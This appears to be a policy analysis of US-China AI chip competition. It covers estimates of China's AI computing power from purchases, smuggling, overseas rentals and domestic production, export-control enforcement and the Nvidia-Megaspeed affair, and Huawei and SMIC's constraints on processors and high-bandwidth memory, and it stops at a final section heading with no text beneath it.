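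A first agreement would do better to limit the number of chips at large sites, or require countries to disclose it, than to limit what companies train on them. Chip counts would still be useful to track or limit, since the largest training runs need many chips. Remote off-switches would be hard for either country to accept even if they worked, because whichever country controlled them could shut down the other's AI industry.

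### Whether China would keep an agreement

Opponents of an agreement reply that China would cheat. The trade truce gives them some support. The White House said in November 2025 that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths, yet the licensing rules of April 2025 are apparently still in force. Either China broke its promise or the White House overstated it. Either way, the trouble came from a loosely worded deal without inspectors, so it is a poor guide to how China would behave under inspection. Beijing has similar reason to doubt Washington, because American policy on chip sales has changed so often.

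A secret site with 100,000 H100s would need around 140 megawatts of power, and inspectors could look for its power lines and heat. Smaller sites would be easier to hide, and developers are learning to train one model across several sites. Startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents. Those models are far smaller than the leading ones, so for now this is a limited way to cheat on an agreement.

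Chips outside the register are a bigger problem. The register would cover new chips from TSMC fairly easily, but countries would also have to declare the millions they already own, including any that Chinese companies smuggled in. SMIC would have to open its factories to inspectors, or Huawei's chips could go uncounted. Belfield's main reward for cooperating is access to the best foreign chips, and Beijing has been turning away H200s to protect its own industry. It might want chips better than the H200, but its policy so far suggests this reward would appeal more to Alibaba than to the Chinese government.

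The opportunity for an agreement may not last, because compliance gets harder to check as more companies and countries learn to make advanced chips. Ansari cites an estimate that meters on chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work started now, they would be common between about 2032 and 2034. By then, China may be making many more of its own chips.

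## How much computing power China has and where it comes from

An agreement to limit AI chips would have to begin with a count of each country's chips, and nobody has a reliable count for China. Smugglers hide what they sell, cloud companies don't say who rents from them, and the Chinese government publishes a total in exaflops without explaining how it measures them. Supercomputer rankings don't provide a reliable count either. According to The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), an official figure from April 2026 was more than 6,000 times the computing power China has on the Top500 list of the world's fastest machines.

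Researchers estimate China's total AI computing power either by adding up the chips that Chinese companies have bought, smuggled, made and rented, or by working out how many chips those companies would need for the AI work they do.

### Adding up the chips

In April 2026 ChinaTalk published one estimate of each kind. The two writers, Aqib Zakaria and Nick Corvino, didn't compare numbers until they had finished, and both arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Zakaria counted chips:

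| Source of the chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.35 million | 16% |
| Chinese production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Rental abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 100% |

The figure for legal imports is the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD publish financial accounts. These imports include about 1.5 million Nvidia H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. The H20 is arguably better than an H100 for inference, so the total understates what China can do with those chips.

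Unit sales can be misleading because Huawei may have supplied more computing power to China than Nvidia in 2025, despite selling fewer chips. Nvidia sold 2.2 million of the roughly 4 million AI chips sold in China that year, and Huawei sold 812,000, according to Chinese figures in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026). Nvidia's chips would have equaled about 330,000 H100s in computing power if all of them were H20s. Huawei's would have equaled up to 620,000 if all of them were its better model, the Ascend 910C.

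Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese production in Zakaria's table. He took the speeds of Chinese chips from their specifications, and the chips may run slower in use.

The figures for smuggling and rental are much less reliable. Zakaria produced them with Monte Carlo simulations, in which a computer picks a random value for each unknown from a range the researcher considers plausible, calculates the total, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of results shows how uncertain the total is, but only if the ranges are sensible. After American prosecutors described one large smuggling case involving servers from the American company Supermicro, Zakaria's middle estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000. For rentals, he had to guess how much he had failed to find. He asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their computing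 power served Chinese firms, and none would tell him.

### Working back from workloads

Corvino started from what Chinese companies do with AI. He estimated that work for businesses was the largest category of inference, using about 50,000 H100-equivalents. He based this on an estimate of American business use from OpenAI's published figures and assumed that China's was 40% as large. He put surveillance, military and industrial uses at 45,000, the number he said he trusted least, and recommendation systems at 30,000. He estimated that about 300 million casual users needed only about 1,000 in total, since each sends a few short questions a day.

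For training, Corvino took the chip-hours that DeepSeek had disclosed for its V3 model, raised them by half because he suspected underreporting, and estimated how many such runs all Chinese developers do in a year. The rest is arithmetic, which ChinaTalk sets out:

1. Inference keeps 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock.
2. Chips in use for inference are busy only about 55% of the time, because demand falls at night and operators keep some in reserve. So 237,000 ÷ 0.55 = 431,000.
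3. Training takes 298 million chip-hours a year. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilization, each chip provides 2,336 hours, and 298 million ÷ 2,336 = 128,000.
4. Together that makes about 559,000, the fewest chips that could do the work.
5. Many more chips are in transit, awaiting installation or idle between jobs. Corvino assumed that only 20% of the whole stock is in use, and 559,000 ÷ 0.20 = 2.8 million.

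The last step divides the earlier result by 20%, which multiplies it by five. Corvino chose 20% after conversations with other researchers and had no measurement to support it. He thought any figure from 10% to 30% was plausible, which gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million.

The step also seems to count some idle chips twice. Corvino defined the 20% as the share of all Chinese chips in use at a given moment, but he divided 559,000 by it, which already includes chips that are idle part of the time. On average, about 271,000 of those chips are working, 237,000 on inference and 34,000 on training. Dividing 271,000 by 20% gives about 1.4 million chips, half of Corvino's total and below the bottom of Zakaria's range.

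The match between the two estimates is therefore weak evidence that either is right. Corvino's method is more useful for showing that China's known AI workloads seem to need only a small share of its chips. Either many of the chips are idle, or Chinese companies do a lot of AI work that outsiders can't see.

### Why newer estimates are higher

In October 2026 the Institute for Progress estimated that China had access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and would have 8.8 million in 2027. The institute attributes 24% of the 2026 total to remote access and 22% to smuggling, according to a Wall Street Journal article in Mint. American-designed chips would make up about 65% of the 2027 total, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by the Russian technology site ServerNews.

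The institute counts the same four sources of chips as Zakaria, so most of the gap between their totals is probably due to timing. Zakaria's sales data largely stop at the end of 2025, while the institute's total includes another year of purchases and production. The institute's percentages translate into about 1.1 million rented H100-equivalents and 1 million smuggled, leaving 2.5 million for legal imports and Chinese production together, compared with Zakaria's 1.4 million or so. More than half of the increase comes from these two sources, which are the least secret. That is plausible, since Huawei kept producing and Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026 that fall just under the American limits, according to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit.

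Other sources allow rough checks on the estimates of computing power inside China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling, implies that China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents inside its borders at the end of 2025, close to Zakaria's figure of 1.8 million without rentals. Epoch AI also found from customs records that China has about 10% of the world's AI computing power. If the world had 34 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, China's share would be about 3.4 million. The Institute for Progress puts the figure at 3.5 million without rentals.

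In November 2026, ChinaTalk built a new model and used it to estimate that rentals provide about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, or a fifth of China's total computing power. This implies a total of around 6 million.

| Estimate | Date | Includes chips rented abroad | Million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, implied by its smuggling study | End of 2025 | No | 1.9 |
| ChinaTalk, counting chips | About the end of 2025 | Yes | 2.8 |
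| ChinaTalk, from workloads | Early 2026 | Yes | 2.8 |
| Epoch AI, from its customs-based share | Mid-2026 | No | 3.4 |
| Chinese government, if it counts 16-bit operations | September 2026 | Presumably not | 2.6 |
| Institute for Progress | 2026 | Yes | 4.6 |
| ChinaTalk, implied by its new model | November 2026 | Yes | About 6 |
| Institute for Progress, forecast | 2027 | Yes | 8.8 |

China most likely had 2 to 3 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026 and has 4.5 to 6 million now, counting what it rents. The estimates share much of their data, especially Epoch AI's figures for chip sales, so they could all be wrong in the same direction.

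The institute made its 2027 forecast before the November rule on remote access. It also expects much faster growth than the official Chinese forecast does. Liu Wenqiang, deputy head of a state research center, expects China to have close to 10,000 exaflops of AI computing power by 2030, 24 Chasa reports. If those are 16-bit operations, they equal about 10 million H100s, a level the institute expects China to nearly reach in 2027.

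ServerNews also repeats the institute's claim that the United States has about 16 times China's computing power for training AI. That ratio can't cover all chips, because 16 times China's 4.6 million is 74 million, more than twice the estimated world stock in mid-2026. It must compare something narrower, perhaps the chips that leading developers use for training.

### Rented chips

A Chinese company that rents chips abroad gets the newest Nvidia hardware in a working data center, with Nvidia's support. Distance matters little for training because the data only has to be moved once. 80,000 Hours describes how four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025, where they had rented about 300 servers. Each carried a suitcase with 15 hard drives, because sending their data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model there and bring it home on the flight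 back.

In April, ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use rented chips for large training runs, because of delays on the connection to China. But in November it counted rented chips among the best that China has for training. It found that rentals made up about a third of China's computing power in clusters of more than 2,000 chips. Rentals make up only a fifth of China's total computing power, because many of China's own chips are in smaller clusters.

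Rentals' share of the total fell from more than a third in April to a fifth, because ChinaTalk's implied total doubled while rentals grew only from about 1 million H100-equivalents to 1.2 million. Even that growth looks low, because data centers in Johor in Malaysia and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam, whose tenants are probably Chinese, added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. The April estimate of rentals was therefore probably too high, which is unsurprising because much of it was an allowance for undiscovered leases.

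Three sites in Johor contain about 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI has linked to Chinese tenants. DayOne runs two of them, and Bridge Data Centres runs the third. Most of the rest is at an Oracle site on Batam. ByteDance also uses a cluster of Nvidia chips in Norway. This concentration is partly a result of how researchers look for rentals, so policing them may be harder than it suggests. A new campus shows up in satellite pictures and planning documents, while a Chinese startup that rents a few hundred servers from a small cloud company leaves hardly any trace. ChinaTalk reported hearing many stories of Chinese customers seeking such deals.

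Six leading models from four Chinese companies contain indirect evidence that their developers used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee. The US government has never allowed Blackwell sales to China, so the companies must have rented or smuggled the chips, but this evidence can't show which.

### Evidence of smuggling

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000. The low figure would make smuggling a minor source of China's computing power, while the high figure would mean it supplied more than legal imports and Chinese production combined.

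Epoch AI reached the estimate from both ends of the trade. At the export end, it listed every case of allegedly diverted or missing chips in indictments and news investigations. These add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced the total for allegations that might be false and chips that never arrived, and raised it for undiscovered smuggling. Its middle assumption is that about 25% of diversion has come to light, a figure based partly on comparisons with tax evasion and corporate fraud. At that rate, each recorded chip represents four diverted chips, compared with ten if the rate is 10% and 1.25 if it is 80%. The export-side calculation gave a middle estimate of 530,000.

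At the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the chips each one sells. Reporters had found 70 to 100 shops and brokers in China offering banned chips in 2024, and selling them isn't illegal there. Epoch AI used a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year per seller and added an allowance for buyers who smuggle chips without a broker. Its middle estimate was 700,000.

The two results overlap, which is reassuring, but both rely largely on the same few newspapers and court cases. Other estimates are not much of a check either, because Zakaria built on CNAS's estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed much of CNAS's method for the Chinese end of its estimate.

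Trade statistics avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on authorities catching smugglers. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, where $2.5 billion bought about 141,000 H100-equivalents, the $3.2 billion difference would pay for roughly 180,000.

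But the gap doesn't prove that the servers contained banned chips, because customs records don't usually name the chip inside a server. Two countries' figures can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through Singapore or Hong Kong, though a difference of more than six to one is hard to explain that way. The method also misses smugglers who deceive customs officers in both countries.

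The best evidence about who gets the chips comes from C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade. It searched Chinese procurement records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were buried in large contracts with small suppliers, and most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry. C4ADS also traced 50 shipments worth $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. One Hong Kong company traded $8.7 million worth in a single day in March 2025, shortly before Washington tightened its controls, according to *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (Tom's Hardware).

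These records show that banned chips reach institutions the controls were meant to keep them from, but they are little help in estimating how many. At the roughly $30,000 per chip that the universities paid, all the purchases and shipments together come to about 500 chips, around a thousandth of the 466,000 in Epoch AI's middle estimate. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade.

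American indictments contain the most detail about how large operations work, because investigators can seize messages and company records. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged Supermicro's co-founder, Wally Liaw, and two associates with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company, according to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*. The indictment specifically describes only $510 million worth as having reached China, all in April and May 2025, but prosecutors appear to believe that at least half of the $2.5 billion did. The case hasn't gone to trial.

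Very little of the recorded smuggling is proven. Cases involving Supermicro and Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, account for about 90% of the H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's list. No court has ruled on the Supermicro charges, and the Megaspeed figure comes from journalists. A plea deal in another case covers 1,776 H100s that apparently reached China, or 0.6% of the total. Indictments also mostly cover smugglers who made mistakes.

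This evidence shows that smugglers have brought many chips into China, probably hundreds of thousands, but not whether those chips supply a tenth of the country's computing power or a third. The Institute for Progress's estimate of 22% is in the middle of that range. It is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate if smugglers brought in another 350,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, which is fewer than Epoch AI thinks they brought in during 2025.

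### Inspectors, permits and tracking

The US government long had very few people to check where chips went after a sale. In 2025 the Commerce Department had eight export-control officers abroad, and only one, based in Singapore, covered all of Southeast Asia. The department should have 20 worldwide by the end of 2026 and could have 65 a year later if Congress provides the money. It is adding officers in Malaysia and Thailand.

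More officers will help only if they see the real chips. In December 2025 an officer visited a warehouse in Southeast Asia to check on a company's Nvidia servers. The company had allegedly sent the servers to China and replaced them with dummies bearing stickers peeled from the originals. The visit later helped the prosecution. But officers often arrange their visits directly with the sites, which gives dishonest operators time to prepare.

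Smugglers have also disguised real chips. One network replaced the Nvidia labels with those of an invented brand, and moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips. In the year to spring 2026, BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties over the smuggling of semiconductor technology to China. But one scheme on the scale alleged in the Supermicro case could bring in more than $1 billion in profit, because smugglers can resell servers for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price.

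Permits in transit countries seem to have worked better. In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said Washington wanted his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025). When the United States threatened to restrict Malaysia's supply, Malaysia began requiring permits to export advanced chips. China's imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours.

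Such a sharp fall suggests that much of the earlier trade would not have passed official review. Some of the chips may have taken another route, since C4ADS also found shipments through Vietnam and India, but a longer route costs smugglers money and involves more people who might expose them. The permits also require little work from Washington, because Malaysia administers them.

Nvidia announced on November 30, 2026, that it had deployed software called Fleet Intelligence to track the location of its chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Smugglers will leave the software off if chips can run without it, although a chip that stops reporting would still give inspectors a reason to visit. It also can't help much with the hundreds of thousands of chips that are probably in China already.

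### Megaspeed and Nvidia

Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, containing at least 136,000 chips. Nvidia inventoried Megaspeed's sites and found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips. Journalists couldn't account for the remaining 50,000, which may have gone to China or been in storage or at sites the inventory left out. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of them reached China.

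A Chinese gaming company owned Megaspeed until 2023, when it passed to a Singaporean firm whose owners C4ADS couldn't identify. C4ADS reports only that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion worth of goods and may have owners with Chinese ties, although Tom's Hardware says the full amount went to China. The Commerce and Justice Departments have confirmed a criminal investigation but announced no charges.

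Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, put Megaspeed on a no-sale list in June 2025 after some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments were blocked. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, 2026, after reports that he had an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. The board reinstated him 11 days later under pressure from President Trump, according to IBTimes UK's *'I Think You Sold Out Your Country'* (2026). Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026) reports that the FBI is looking into the former Megaspeed executive's alleged links to the Chinese government, and that the attorney general said in November that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion.

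The relationship matters for export controls if it affected how Nvidia dealt with a customer it had reason to distrust. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that he had shared no confidential information and had learned of the no-sale decision only later. He acknowledged that he hadn't reported the relationship to the board or the government, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

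Huang also conceded that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He blamed a supply chain in which the chips pass to "our customers' customers' customer". He said that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed and had never knowingly sold to a smuggler. Senator Elizabeth Warren contrasted this with his earlier claims that Nvidia tracked every chip, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*.

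Huang's admission confirms that smuggling happens, which few people outside Nvidia still doubted, but doesn't show how much. His explanation is plausible, since Nvidia sells most chips to server makers and seldom deals with the final user. But it doesn't explain why Nvidia, which stopped selling to Megaspeed in 2025, still couldn't say in December 2026 where the chips had gone. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said after hearing Teter that Nvidia seemed to have had the controls of a video game company, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

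Nvidia has since created a chief compliance officer position and a board committee on export controls. Two bills that would tighten chip controls, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, have support in both parties. The Senate committee also authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he doesn't appear on December 17. Trump, however, is defending the company, and wrote on the day of the hearing that lawmakers should drop the matter if they found nothing.

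### Malaysia after the November rule

The rule on remote access started to affect the rental business almost at once. A day after it took effect, the Malaysian arm of Damac, a Dubai company, canceled a $49 million purchase of land for a data center and gave up its deposit. It had announced the purchase four days earlier. Damac provides infrastructure for Alibaba's use of Nvidia chips, a person familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal. Oracle had already canceled a five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November, after American officials raised concerns.

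The big Johor sites are still operating, and their existing leases can continue without a license until February 17, 2027. Operators expect few licenses to be granted, so many are looking for other customers. Aolani, a Singaporean cloud company that had about $2.5 billion of hardware at the start of 2026, relies heavily on ByteDance. It signed an American AI company in September and wants Americans to make up at least 70% of its customers by mid-2027. Some operators had prepared by writing contracts that let them cut off Chinese customers if American rules changed.

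American companies are short of computing power, so they could probably fill much of the space in Johor, especially if operators lower their prices. The chips already there would then serve the American side of the contest. The loss would mainly affect Chinese companies' ability to train models. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, has told analysts that it will slow the training of the company's Hunyuan models.

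How much China loses depends on how many leases end. ChinaTalk estimates that each tenth of China's rented computing power the rule cuts off will put China's large clusters a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028. If the rule cut off half, the delay would be five or six months. The exemption for recommendation systems could shorten the delay, and so could middlemen. Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a Chinese consultancy, thinks middlemen may be able to lease chips for Chinese companies in places such as Japan and Kazakhstan.

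Some of the chips may also end up in China. People in the industry told the Wall Street Journal that small operators with only Chinese customers might find it more profitable to vanish and smuggle their hardware into China. That would be worse for Washington than the leases, because American officials can inspect a data center in Johor or cut off its supply of new chips, but can do neither to one in China.

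## Whether China can make enough advanced chips

Chinese companies that lose access to rented or smuggled Nvidia chips will need more chips from Chinese designers, especially Huawei. Huawei can design an AI chip and SMIC can make the processor, but neither SMIC nor China's memory makers can yet produce powerful chips in large numbers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

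### Processors without EUV

SMIC prints its patterns with deep ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of 193 nanometers, compared with 13.5 for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The longer wavelength can't print the finest lines in a single pass, so SMIC splits a pattern into several coarser ones and prints them in turn, with the lines of each falling between the lines of the last. Every extra pass takes machine time and must line up almost perfectly with the earlier ones, which adds cost and more chances to ruin a chip.

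SMIC's best mass-production process, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half the 224 million of the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to be only about 20% denser, and TSMC to stay roughly twice as dense through 2030. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a teardown of a Huawei phone chip made on N+3, which found that density had improved but the chip was much less efficient than foreign rivals' chips.

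AI chips are especially prone to manufacturing faults because they are large. Faults occur roughly at random across a wafer, so a bigger die (a single piece of silicon) is more likely to contain one. If there are D faults per square millimeter, a share e^(−D×A) of dies with area A will have none. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimeter Huawei phone processor. If 70% of those work, there is about one fault for every 384 square millimeters, and the formula gives the other rows of this table.

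| Die | Area (square millimeters) | Share without a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei phone processor | 137 | 70% (assumed) |
| Ascend 950, each of two dies | 400 | 35% |
| Ascend 910C, each of two dies | 665 | 18% |
| Close to the largest die a machine can print | 800 | 12% |

SMIC keeps its actual yields secret, and designers can sometimes switch off the faulty part of a die and sell the rest. But the calculation shows why Huawei gave its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, much smaller dies than the 910C. At this fault rate, the smaller size would double the share of dies that work. It also made the chip weaker. The 950 counts as 0.5 H100-equivalents, compared with 0.76 for the older 910C, although the 950 can use fast low-precision formats that the 910C lacks.

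Low yields waste wafers, but SMIC seems to have enough wafers for Huawei's present needs. About 140 dies of 400 square millimeters fit on one wafer. If 35% of them work, one wafer yields enough for about 25 Ascend 950s, at two dies each. Making 1.5 million Ascend 950s in a year would therefore take about 5,000 wafers a month. The research firm SemiAnalysis conservatively estimates SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

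But phone makers and other AI chip designers want the same production lines. Hindustan Times reports that SMIC is expanding slowly because it struggles to get high-end tools. Huawei is building its own factories. According to a 2025 Financial Times report relayed by Geopolitechs, three of them would together produce more than SMIC did at the time on comparable lines.

### The dies that came from TSMC

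Huawei's output so far is poor evidence of what SMIC can do, because many of the processors came from Taiwan. Huawei ordered them from TSMC through front companies, mainly a Chinese chip designer called Sophgo. In 2025 Blablová and Rahman put the number at over 2 million dies, and other estimates exceed 2.9 million. TSMC, which says it followed the rules, stopped supplying Sophgo and reported the matter to the authorities.

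The higher figure would cover nearly all the older Ascend chips. For late 2024 and 2025, Epoch AI counts about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, with one die each, and 610,000 910Cs, with two. It expects another 430,000 910Cs in 2026. If Huawei lost a fifth of its chips in packaging, all these chips would take about 3 million dies. SMIC probably made some of these dies, but it didn't need to make many.

This helps explain why Huawei beat the forecasts. It reportedly aimed to make 400,000 Ascend chips in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that it made 800,000. Huawei is less likely to beat forecasts again, because the Ascend 950 depends much more on SMIC and the November 2026 rule makes it harder to order from foreign foundries.

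### Memory

Memory currently limits Huawei more than processors do. Before the December 2024 American ban on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) took effect, Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks, mostly from Samsung. Each Huawei 910C chip needs eight stacks. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stockpile and will run out in 2026.

CXMT, China's main memory maker, has begun producing HBM3, which South Korean companies first shipped in 2022. Only about a fifth of the HBM3 it makes is usable, according to Hindustan Times. HBM3 is made by stacking thin memory dies, and one bad die can spoil the whole stack. If each of eight dies had an 82% chance of being good, about a fifth of the stacks would work. If that chance rose to 97%, nearly four-fifths would work. CXMT's usable output could therefore rise quickly once it fixes its main manufacturing problems.

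CXMT is also expanding. SemiAnalysis estimates that it will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier, and 100,000 by the end of 2028. It takes about five months to turn those wafers into finished AI chips, so most of the 2026 expansion will affect AI chip output in 2027.

Huawei has adapted by selling the Ascend 950 in two versions. To answer a question, a model processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then generates the answer piece by piece, which takes a lot of memory bandwidth. The 950PR is for processing prompts and uses cheaper, slower memory. Huawei calls this memory a kind of HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to the ordinary memory in phones and laptops. The 950DT has real HBM and is for generating answers and for training.

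The table gives Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's chip production in 2026. The last column is calculated from the chips' speeds, and its total is within 2% of Epoch AI's own figure of 880,000.

| Chip | Memory | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
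| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 870,000 |

Only 16% of the chips have Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). About a third of the chips, with more than 40% of the computing power, still depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. The smuggling figures are very uncertain because Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

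The shortage is already affecting buyers. Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 60% and blamed a lack of components, according to the Russian edition of the business magazine Inc. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips in Inner Mongolia, which is half of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year.

### Comparing the output estimates

Epoch AI calculated Huawei's chip production from its memory supply. It estimated how much memory Huawei could get from each source, divided that by the amount each chip needs, and multiplied by the chips' speed. The result was 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, Huawei's output reaches only 6% of Nvidia's.

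The Institute for Progress, which Feith cites, has a lower estimate of 1% to 2%. It estimates that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million from the United States. A B300 has about two and a half times the 8-bit speed of an H100, so Huawei's range is roughly 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents. This is more than Epoch AI thinks Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone, but less than half of Epoch AI's total, so the two organizations may disagree mainly about how much other memory Huawei can use.

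Chris McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, made deliberately generous assumptions about how many chips Huawei would produce: 800,000 in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Even at those volumes, he estimated that Huawei would produce only 5%, 4% and 2% as much computing power as Nvidia in those years. His 2025 assumption was double the highest public estimate, but it turned out to be about right. His conclusion still holds because it depends more on the weakness of each chip than on the number of chips.

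Huawei's own figures are harder to use because they seem inconsistent. In 2025 it planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Epoch AI cites a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million finished chips in 2026. But Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue that year, which would be only $8,000 per chip if it were paid for all 1.5 million. The weaker 910B cost about $16,000, so either the 950PR is very cheap or Huawei will be paid for fewer than 1.5 million chips in 2026.

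### Huawei's roadmap

In the speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025), Xu, one of Huawei's chairmen, promised to double the computing power of Ascend chips about once a year. Huawei is ahead of that schedule. In September 2026 it moved the launch of the 960DT, its next training chip, from the end of 2027 to the first quarter of that year, according to Reuters' *China's Huawei Sets 2027 Launch For New AI Chips* (2026). The 960PR is due in the third quarter of 2027, the 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029.

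Huawei's 960 should perform about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, the same as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Its memory will be much better than the H100's, with about as much bandwidth as Nvidia's B300. But a launch date doesn't show how many chips Huawei can make, and each 960 needs more high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei's scarcest component. Infobae's *Huawei adelanta tres trimestres el lanzamiento de su chip Ascend 960DT* (2026) gives figures for a complete system that work out to about 250 gigabytes of HBM per chip, compared with 96 gigabytes in the version of the 950DT that Epoch AI expects Huawei to ship this year.

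Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Nvidia would have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei that year, down from 73 times in 2026, but it would get about 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, up from about 3 times. Even smuggling ten times as much HBM as Chinese suppliers provide would bring Huawei to only 11% of Nvidia's output in 2028.

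Epoch AI considered a rough, optimistic scenario for 2030 in which China's HBM production grows 18-fold from its level at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. That is less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028, but several times all the AI computing power China has today.

### Linking many weaker chips

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Xu acknowledged that mainland China would lag in chip manufacturing "for a relatively long time" and presented large systems called SuperPoDs as the answer. The first one links 384 Ascend 910Cs with optical cables, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips. ServerNews reports that Huawei says it has put more than 1,000 of these systems into operation.

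Based on the chip specifications that Blablová and Rahman give, 384 Ascend 910Cs perform about 1.8 times as many 16-bit operations per second as 72 of Nvidia's B200s. They draw 269 kilowatts, 3.7 times the 72 kilowatts that the B200s draw. Each operation therefore uses about twice as much electricity, not counting the cables and switches that connect the chips. China can manage this because its electricity is cheap. The extra memory needed is a more serious problem, because matching one B200 takes three 910Cs, which together contain twice as much HBM.

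The newer Atlas 950 links up to 8,192 chips. ServerNews reports that Huawei says the system is already in large-scale commercial use. Xu said in 2025 that it would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's planned rack of 72 Rubin chips. By Huawei's own comparison, then, each Nvidia chip has about as much computing power as 17 Ascend chips.

A system this large also has trouble moving data. In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can exchange data at full speed at once. Huawei can't do that with 8,192 chips, so it groups them into racks of 64 and pods of 1,024. Data going to a distant chip passes through shared links that may be congested. This matters less for mixture-of-experts models, because software can spread their parts across many chips and keep the heaviest traffic local. Huawei hasn't published measurements showing how well the whole system works.

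Huawei may also be scaling back. In 2025 it said the system after that, the Atlas 960, would have 15,488 chips, but the version it presented in September 2026 has 4,096. The analyst Rui Ma said Huawei should explain the difference, according to Infobae. Several of these systems can be joined into larger clusters, but over slower connections.

### Why Chinese chips can dominate sales but not computing power

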